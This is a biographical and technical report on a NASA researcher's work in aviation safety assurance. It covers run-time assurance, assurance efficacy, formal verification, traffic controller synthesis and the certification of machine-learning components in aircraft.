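The FAA has since used the concept of operations in certifying individual drones. Its final criteria for the Wingcopter 198 require one (FAA, 2022), and the proposed concept for Wing's Hummingbird delivery drone includes a 400-foot ceiling (Federal Register, 2024). But both aircraft would fly over people, so their designers could not treat a crash as harmless. The similarity in approach does not establish that the NASA study influenced the FAA. Some crop-spraying operators have avoided the certification problem by using small drones. An FAA letter describes a December 2022 exemption that allowed Pegasus Spray Midwest to spray with drones under 55 pounds.

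### NASA posts and honors

Neogi held two project roles in 2021. According to AIAA, one was technical lead for Assurance of Responsible Automation in the Advanced Air Mobility project, within a subproject on automated flight and contingency management. The project was preparing for new kinds of flight, including urban air mobility, the proposed use of mostly small electric aircraft to carry passengers and cargo over cities. NASA's *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022) describes the subproject's aims as developing automation that would simplify piloting in cities and recommending how to certify it.

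She was also a subproject manager in System-Wide Safety, which develops ways to detect and reduce risks across aviation as new aircraft and automation arrive. She had earlier been a staff scientist at NASA Headquarters in the Office of the Chief Scientist, which advises the agency's leaders on science. The exact dates of that post and the starting dates of her two project roles are unclear.

Neogi also researched electric aircraft for cities in these years. Wasson, Neogi and colleagues, including Maddalon and G. Frank McCormick, wrote a NASA report on assessing the hazards of these aircraft. McCormick had earlier helped write the mock certification basis.

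By 2021 she was an associate fellow of AIAA, a senior grade of membership, and had won its Robert A. Mitcheltree award for young engineers. This is probably the same as her 2012 award from the Hampton Roads section. The section does not use Mitcheltree's name for that award, but he was its Engineer of the Year in 2001. The section lists her Doug P. Ensor award beside the 2012 entry, but the Peninsula Engineers Council may have presented it in 2013, since the council honored the section's 2002 Engineer of the Year in 2003.

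### Assurance efficacy

The crop-spraying study examined what a designer should have to show before an aircraft flies. This is very difficult for some systems, and Neogi, Young and Dill, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2022), point to software too complex to analyze fully and to systems that may respond differently to the same situation. Other problems, such as unexpected encounters with other aircraft, may appear only in flight.

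With run-time assurance, part of the safety argument relies on checks made during flight. A monitor watches a function that engineers cannot fully trust, and if the aircraft approaches an unsafe state, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup. Engineers must be able to assure the monitor to a higher standard than the function it watches. The backup must always keep the aircraft safe or return it to safety, and the handover must not create a new hazard.

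Assurance efficacy is a way to compare such backups, which the authors call mitigations. For a given architecture (the arrangement of monitors, backups and switching logic), it is the amount by which a mitigation reduces the operational risk from a hazard. In symbols,

E(m, h) = R₀(h) − Rₘ(h),

where R₀(h) is the risk from hazard h without the mitigation and Rₘ(h) is the risk with mitigation m in place.

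Adding these reductions across hazards can mislead. Suppose hazard A can kill people, hazard B can only damage the aircraft, and each has a risk score of 100. One mitigation cuts A to 20 and leaves B at 100, a total reduction of 80. Another cuts A to 60 and B to 40, a total reduction of 100. The second has the larger total reduction but leaves three times as much risk of death.

For this reason Neogi and her co-authors propose only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of mitigations have no ranking. They do not rank two mitigations that address different hazards. They also do not treat two mitigations as equal if one makes an accident less likely and the other makes it less severe, even when both reduce the calculated risk by the same amount.

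They also warn against quantifying how well assurance works too soon, because nobody can yet validate risk estimates for aircraft that exist only as concepts. Existing safety targets came from experience. In October 2022 Neogi sat on a panel about safety levels for new aircraft, and NASA's slides for it show how regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure for airliners. They started from about one fatal accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to system failures, and divided that share among an assumed 100 critical failure conditions. Urban air taxis have no comparable accident history.

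The concept's main weakness is that it has two meanings. It is defined in terms of how much risk a mitigation removes, but the authors also suggest using it as a proxy for how hard a function is to assure. These can conflict, since an elaborate mitigation may remove more risk than a simple one and be much harder to verify. The authors leave defining and combining the measures to future work.

### What the tests had shown

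The test system was a small drone that could respond to trouble in five ways: return to base, land at a prepared site, land at an unprepared one, land immediately or hold position. Ancel and Johnson (2022) describe the onboard automation, which runs independently of the autopilot. One part, Safeguard, warns when the drone is approaching a limit such as a no-fly zone. Young, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues call it an independent safety net in *SAFEGUARD*.

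The drone hovers after an early warning from Safeguard while the pilot decides what to do, and lands immediately after an urgent one. Another program estimates risks from the battery, engine, wind and people nearby, and can recommend a response even when Safeguard has issued no warning. The software that chooses the final response first checks that the autopilot can carry it out.

Neogi and colleagues identified 472 relevant failures among more than 90,000 possible software test cases, and removing duplicates left 92. They ran all 92 on the ground with flight logs and a simulator, fixed the design errors they found and reran the cases. The tests checked whether the software chose the expected response. Measuring assurance efficacy would also have required comparing the risk with and without each response.

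Flight tests began in fall 2021 and were still under way when the paper was written, so they had not yet shown that the concept helps designers choose well. Ancel (2024) describes a later flight campaign that used the same kind of onboard risk assessment, and cites Neogi's group for the run-time approach. The architecture therefore stayed in use, but this does not by itself validate assurance efficacy as a measure.

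### Checking decisions before flight

Contingency management means detecting a failure or unexpected event in flight and choosing a safe response. A drone can follow a fixed table of responses when its designers can list the likely failures, but an air taxi over a city may need more judgment. Gregory (2020), which Neogi co-wrote, describes an aircraft that would track its own condition and surroundings, work out what it could still do, and decide whether to continue or change its mission.

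In *Assuring Intelligent Systems*, Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021) used formal methods in the design of learning systems, with contingency management for UAS as the application. dblp lists Neogi as first author. She had been publishing with Siddhartha Bhattacharyya since 2018, when they and three others wrote about formal assurance for cooperating autonomous agents.

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) notes that Bhattacharyya's group had already automated one way to check such an agent. The group translated agents written in Soar, which represents decisions as if-then rules, into models for Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata. A rule might tell a drone to return to base if it loses its radio link and has enough battery. An engineer could then use Uppaal to check whether the drone always starts to return or land within ten seconds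 of losing the link. If it doesn't, Uppaal's counterexample might be a case in which the battery runs low just after the drone turns back to base.

The proof covers only the rules in the model. If the agent can learn new rules, engineers have to repeat the check after it learns one or limit in advance what it can learn. The proof also assumes that the drone's sensors report battery and link status correctly, so run-time monitoring would still be necessary.

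### Building traffic controllers from rules

Between 2019 and 2022, Neogi published four papers on urban air traffic with Suda Bharadwaj, three of them also with Ufuk Topcu. They used controller synthesis, which generates a controller from formal rules instead of checking one that an engineer has written. A rule might allow no more than three aircraft to land at once.

For a safety rule and a finite model, synthesis treats the problem as a game between the controller and the traffic. The program starts with all the states that satisfy the rule. It removes any state from which no move by the controller leads to a remaining state whatever the traffic does. It repeats this until it can remove no more. If the starting state remains, the controller can always satisfy the rule by choosing moves that keep it within the remaining states.

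Synthesis resembles the backward search in Neogi's thesis but improves on it by separating the controller's choices from the traffic's actions. Her earlier algorithm could delete a dangerous transition even if the designer had no control over it. Synthesis also supplies the response that the thesis left to the engineer.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about the traffic. Suppose a landing pad can take one aircraft every two minutes and three can wait nearby. If a new aircraft may arrive every minute, the waiting area will eventually overflow under any controller, and synthesis will report that no solution exists. If arrivals are at least two minutes apart, a solution exists, but its guarantee no longer holds if two aircraft arrive together.

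Computation time is another difficulty. *Near-Optimal Reactive Synthesis Incorporating Runtime Information* (2020), a paper outside Neogi's list, tests a controller that switches strategies as demand changes at three urban landing sites with a shared limit on simultaneous landings. In light traffic, its delays matched those of a controller recomputed for current conditions. The recomputed controller later did better, but it needed too much computation for real-time use. Neogi's work on multi-runway landing sequences had faced a similar obstacle in 2011.

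Neogi's 2021 journal article with Bharadwaj concerned decentralized control, which divides the work among several controllers. Each controller has a smaller problem to solve but must rely on assumptions about its neighbors, as in the modular verification that Neogi presented in 2012. Another of their 2021 papers covered minimum-violation planning, which is used when no plan satisfies every rule. For example, if an aircraft with a nearly empty battery can reach only a landing site closed for noise, the planner can break the noise rule to avoid a crash, provided that someone has ranked the rules beforehand. In 2022 Surya Murthy, Neogi and Bharadwaj studied safe learning, in which a scheduler improves with experience but can choose only actions that its fixed safety rules permit.

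## Machine learning in aircraft: her public position and present post, 2023 to 2026

Neogi and her co-authors could confine their 2022 learning scheduler because they could write down its safety rules. Such rules are much harder to write for a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image. Nobody can list the pixel patterns that show a runway, which is why engineers use machine learning (ML) for the task.

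In January 2025, Neogi gave a seminar on this problem at the University of Illinois, where she had once taught. In *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, Neogi (2025) asked what evidence would be sufficient to show that an ML component meets its requirements. She argued that without an answer, development costs too much, adoption is slow, and the industry takes on risks it cannot measure or manage.

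### Safety depends on the system

Neogi holds that safety is not an intrinsic property of a machine learning component, because the same component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another. A supplier can measure a network's accuracy on a set of images, but cannot call the network safe without knowing how the aircraft will use its output. Her thesis had made a similar point about hazards.

A safety argument therefore needs more than a description of the component. Let S be the specification of what the component does, D the assumptions about how and where the system uses it, E the assumptions about physical conditions outside the designer's control, and R the safety requirement. The argument has to establish that

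S and D and E together imply R.

Engineers must check that the component meets S, that the assumptions hold, and that the implication is valid. In an example invented for this report, S requires a camera system to locate any visible taxiway line to within 30 centimeters, and R requires the wheels to stay on the pavement. If snow covers the line, the component can still meet S while the aircraft rolls onto the grass. The error is the unstated assumption that the line is visible. Neogi also counts expectations about people as assumptions, such as the expectation that a pilot will respond to an alarm in time.

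### What testing and process can show

Neogi regards testing as necessary but insufficient. A few tests of a physical part support broad conclusions because physical behavior is mostly continuous. If a bracket holds 900 kilograms and 1,100 kilograms, it will hold 1,000. But a neural network may classify two images correctly and fail on a third that, to a person, looks like something between them.

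It is also unclear what test coverage means for ML. With ordinary software, engineers can count how many branches of the program their tests exercise. Processing a single image runs nearly all of a neural network's code, so that count is close to its maximum after one test and shows very little about how thorough the testing was.

She accepts that a more rigorous process will probably produce better ML components, but she doesn't accept process as the only evidence. Her stated reason is that correlation does not imply causation. A better reason is that a particular component can still be faulty even if rigor improves components on average. On a July 2025 panel with Neogi, Kim Wasson of the air-taxi company Joby emphasized process, saying that "systems are declared safe based on the ability to demonstrate processes," according to Aerospace America's *Myths Busted*. This fairly describes much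 current practice, but it doesn't answer Neogi's objection.

Her argument has a gap, though, because most of what she says about testing and process would also apply to conventional flight software, which regulators routinely certify. She adapted the argument from *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?*, a 2007 US National Research Council report about software in general, and she compares ML with physical parts. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a 2025 presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies a clearer difference between ML and conventional software. Engineers can trace conventional source code to the requirements it serves, but they cannot do this directly for a design that a machine has derived from data.

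### Claims, evidence and expertise

Neogi's answer, which also comes from the 2007 report, is that developers should make explicit claims that include their assumptions and the level of assurance. They should support these claims with evidence from testing, analysis and process, and they need the expertise to know when to depart from established practice.

The kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A simulation may model the weather or the pilot wrongly. Formal methods can prove a component correct, but often cannot handle large systems. Neogi would combine the different kinds of evidence and also have evaluators examine the developer's staff, track record, process and methods of collecting and maintaining data. Examining the developer is sensible because an outsider cannot easily reconstruct how a company gathered a million images, but it also puts new companies at a disadvantage.

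She advises using ML only when necessary and designing the rest of the system to preserve safety if the ML component fails. The run-time monitors in her 2022 work were meant to do this.

The scheme organizes a safety argument but does not settle her original question of how much evidence is enough. She also leaves open how large a training set must be, how to preserve assurance when a component changes, and what data investigators would need after an accident.

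Her position had changed little in just over a year. In *Standards for AI/ML and Emerging Technologies* (2023), Neogi had already set out her conditions for using ML and warned about premature standards. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, presented at an FAA meeting in March 2024, she added the scheme of claims, evidence and expertise.

### Where to begin

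Neogi would start with machine learning that works offline, in tasks where a mistake endangers nobody. For instance, NASA has tried using large language models to search aviation incident reports for things people did that made a flight safer, and if the model misses a report, researchers just have one fewer example to study.

ML could then move into flight systems, with all learning completed beforehand. The first functions should meet three conditions:

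- they have clearly defined requirements;
- there is a way to check the output;
- there is a way to intervene and limit the harm if the output is wrong.

Under these conditions, ML may still be useful for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. The landing sequences that Neogi studied at Illinois are an example. Finding a good order was slow, but a computer can check the separations in any proposed order almost instantly. Otherwise, the conditions seem to exclude the tasks for which ML is most attractive, since engineers can often program a function directly when its requirements are clear.

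### Taxiway lines

Her own experimental work in these years, with Siddhartha Bhattacharyya's group at the Florida Institute of Technology, was on recognizing painted lines at airports. *AssistTaxi* (Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of more than 300,000 images, first presented at a conference in 2023. The team used three cameras in the cockpit of a small Piper aircraft to film it taxiing, taking off and landing at two Florida airports. Other researchers had mostly relied on flight simulators or private data.

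The collection has little variety for its size. The images come from 15 videos, so neighboring frames are nearly identical, and the team filmed on only two dates, in daylight. Ganeriwala and colleagues acknowledge that the images don't cover other lighting or weather.

Line detectors are trained on images in which someone has marked the line. Khan, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) automated most of this marking in *ALINA*. A person outlines the relevant area in the first frame of a video. For every frame, the program converts that area to a view from above, keeps the pixels whose color and brightness match taxiway paint, and counts them column by column. If a column contains at least 150, the program treats it as part of a line and collects the matching pixels around it. ALINA uses fixed thresholds and no ML, but its output can serve as training data.

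ALINA found 98.45% of the line pixels in 120 reference frames prepared by hand, compared with 91.14% for the method in the AssistTaxi paper. The measure counts only missed pixels, so a program that marked the entire image as a line would score 100%. Khan and colleagues picked the 120 frames themselves, at points where the scene changed. They cite the central limit theorem to argue that these frames represent all 60,249 that ALINA labeled, but that argument holds only for a random sample.

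ALINA then had trouble with runway lines, which are mostly white, while taxiway lines are yellow. The program accepted only pixels with a color saturation of at least 70 on a scale of 255, and white has almost none. In January 2025, Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues reported in *Runway vs. Taxiway* that adjusting the thresholds helped only a little. The program still missed runway lines and sometimes marked the horizon instead.

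They therefore added a neural network, AssistNet, to tell runways from taxiways first. It classified 99.5% of validation images correctly, but the team had used validation results to guide its changes, so the figure is probably too high. Even at that accuracy, a system processing 20 frames a second would misclassify about one frame every ten seconds on average.

None of these papers applies Neogi's three conditions, so the following application is this text's own. Consider a detector that steers a taxiing aircraft:

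- **Requirements.** "Find the line" is too vague, and a percentage of pixels doesn't say how far the aircraft may stray. A usable requirement might be to locate the centerline within half a meter or report that it is not visible.
- **Checking.** Satellite positioning and an airport map can provide a separate estimate. They would also reveal many cases in which the detector confused a runway with a taxiway.
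- **Intervention.** The pilot or an independent system can brake. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but it can be dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

The same detector could therefore be a reasonable early use of ML on taxiways but a poor one at runway crossings.

### Is it too early for standards?

Neogi warns that premature standards could hinder later adoption of ML, create technical debt (shortcuts that are expensive to correct) or set back the entire aviation industry. She would start with functions that already have usable specifications and that engineers know how to build and assure by conventional means.

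She gives no example of a standard that did this kind of damage, but if a standard accepted weak evidence and an approved system then caused an accident, regulators might stop trusting better systems too.

Waiting also has a drawback, because the absence of a standard can keep ML out of aircraft altogether. Brandon Suarez is a vice president at Reliable Robotics, which is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo and passenger aircraft. Aerospace America reported that at a 2026 AIAA forum in San Diego, Suarez called certifying an AI tool "basically a non-starter for a startup company" because there are no rules or standards to follow. The company is using conventional software instead. But it also found that it could do without ML, and in that situation Neogi would advise against using it.

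On the same panel, the standards consultant Anna Dietrich suggested certifying autonomous flight managers through experience, as regulators do with pilots. Aviation already accepts human pilots whose behavior nobody can fully predict. But an examiner who watches a student handle a few situations can rely on long knowledge of how people learn and fail, and a neural network may fail in ways that no person would. A software update could also invalidate the experience, and a flaw in one copy would be present in the whole fleet. Experience gained under tight restrictions could still add useful evidence and would fit Neogi's gradual approach.

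The main standard in preparation is ARP6983/ED-324, from a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE set up in 2019. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

The first edition will cover only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) that ends before the system enters service. It will go no higher than design assurance level C, on a scale from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. It will also exclude human factors and information security. A paper on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027. In the 2026 keynote *Assurance of Machine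 Learning in Aviation*, Kirov expects formal methods to play a large part in meeting the new certification objectives.

The standard is hard to call premature, since it follows seven years of work and has these limits. Its scope is close to the cautious start that Neogi recommends, and her warning applies better to any attempt to extend the standard quickly to level A.

### A test case at the highest level

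In the July 2026 report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE companies explored what level A might require. They designed a hypothetical system to keep an aircraft on the runway centerline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report is not FAA policy.

A small neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading from a camera image. Its training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single runway. A version trained only on afternoon images had an average squared error of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 at night. Training on all conditions reduced the night error to 15.7, still four to six times the error in the morning, afternoon or under overcast skies. This supports Neogi's point that good results in one context are weak evidence of good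 results in another.

The design uses three cameras, each with its own network. If all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system announces a failure. This would catch many isolated errors, but networks with similar training could make the same mistake at night and produce matching estimates. An announcement is also of limited use in the version with no human supervisor, unless the aircraft has another safe way to stop.

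Paul and colleagues built their safety argument on three "overarching properties": the specified behavior is what the users need, the system does what the specification requires, and anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. Their report gives a structure for a level A argument and sets out what a developer would have to prove, but it does not show that this or any other ML system can meet those requirements. They also list as an open question how to give a neural network a failure probability like that of a conventional sensor.

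### Sharing control between people and machines

Many designs for electric air taxis change the pilot's job even without ML. The pilot tells a computer how the aircraft should move, and the computer controls the rotors. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (May 2025), Neogi and four co-authors asked what researchers need to know to judge whether such arrangements are safe. Her co-authors were Mallory Graydon, Jon Holbrook and Jeffrey Maddalon of NASA and the retired certification specialist G. Frank McCormick. They reviewed current rules and standards and three NASA-funded research projects.

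Existing rules treat the aircraft as a tool of the pilot, who is responsible for its safety. If automation takes over a task while the pilot remains responsible for the result, the pilot has the extra work of monitoring the automation. A Penn State team simulated a day of cookie deliveries by drone, with 60 flights and one deteriorating battery. None of the monitoring arrangements the team tried detected the problem perfectly.

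In a second project, a team led by Collins Aerospace trained a software co-pilot to learn when a pilot wanted warnings about sensor errors. The learned preferences settled after about 35 trials with a scripted pilot, but the result depended on the starting values. Neogi and colleagues conclude that deciding when to stop training is "more an art than a science."

The third project, under Nancy Leveson at MIT, examined 101 interactions in aerospace systems. Systems not yet in service tended to share control in more complicated ways, such as by shifting authority between a person and a machine during flight. Leveson's group extended its hazard analysis method to look for dangerous combinations of commands.

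The paper also cites an FAA working group's figures on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Pilots thus had to improvise in about a quarter of the incidents. The figures show that replacing a pilot means replacing abilities that no requirements document lists, but they cover only successful interventions and so don't measure how often pilots fail or make matters worse.

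The paper mainly recommends finding out what people contribute to safety before reassigning their tasks. It also calls for repeatable ways to compare divisions of work, and for research teams that combine engineering with the study of human behavior. It recommends introducing new arrangements in stages, starting where the people exposed to unknown risks have the most to gain, such as in wildland firefighting and hurricane relief. It says standards should come after the research, which is needed to determine what they should contain.

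This is a reasonable program, but the review behind it is not an independent survey. NASA paid for all three projects, and two involved close colleagues of Neogi: her doctoral supervisor Leveson and her frequent co-author Bhattacharyya.

### Panel remarks and present post

Aerospace America attributes only one remark to Neogi from the July 2025 panel in Las Vegas. She said that people in the space industry understand the difference between autonomy and AI well because they have built autonomous systems without AI. The article's list of "myths" about AI came from the panel as a whole, and the moderator made the joke about AI taking over the world.

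She returned to the subject of firefighting at AIAA's SciTech Forum in Orlando, apparently in January 2026. Aerospace America reported her as saying that developers should find limited, safe places to use new technology where it is guaranteed to reduce risk. Her example was using drones and other uncrewed aircraft to keep firefighters out of dangerous areas, which also provides data before wider adoption. She added that developers should consider a technology's possible impact early.

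"Guaranteed" is stronger than the claim in her 2025 paper that new ways of sharing control always add some risk. The two positions are compatible if a drone spares firefighters more danger than it adds. But by her own reasoning about context, data from a forest fire would be only partial evidence for flights over a city.

Both articles give her title as NASA senior technologist for Assured Intelligent Flight Systems. Her November 2023 talk had named the System-Wide Safety project, and it is unclear when she took the newer post. The latest dated record of her work is a talk, *NASA Aeronautics Safety Research and Development* (Neogi, 2026), to AIAA's Intelligent Systems Technical Committee in Dayton, Ohio, on August 13, 2026. It covered NASA's work on predicting hazards and monitoring aviation systems in real time. NASA's entry for the talk lists her at Langley without a title.
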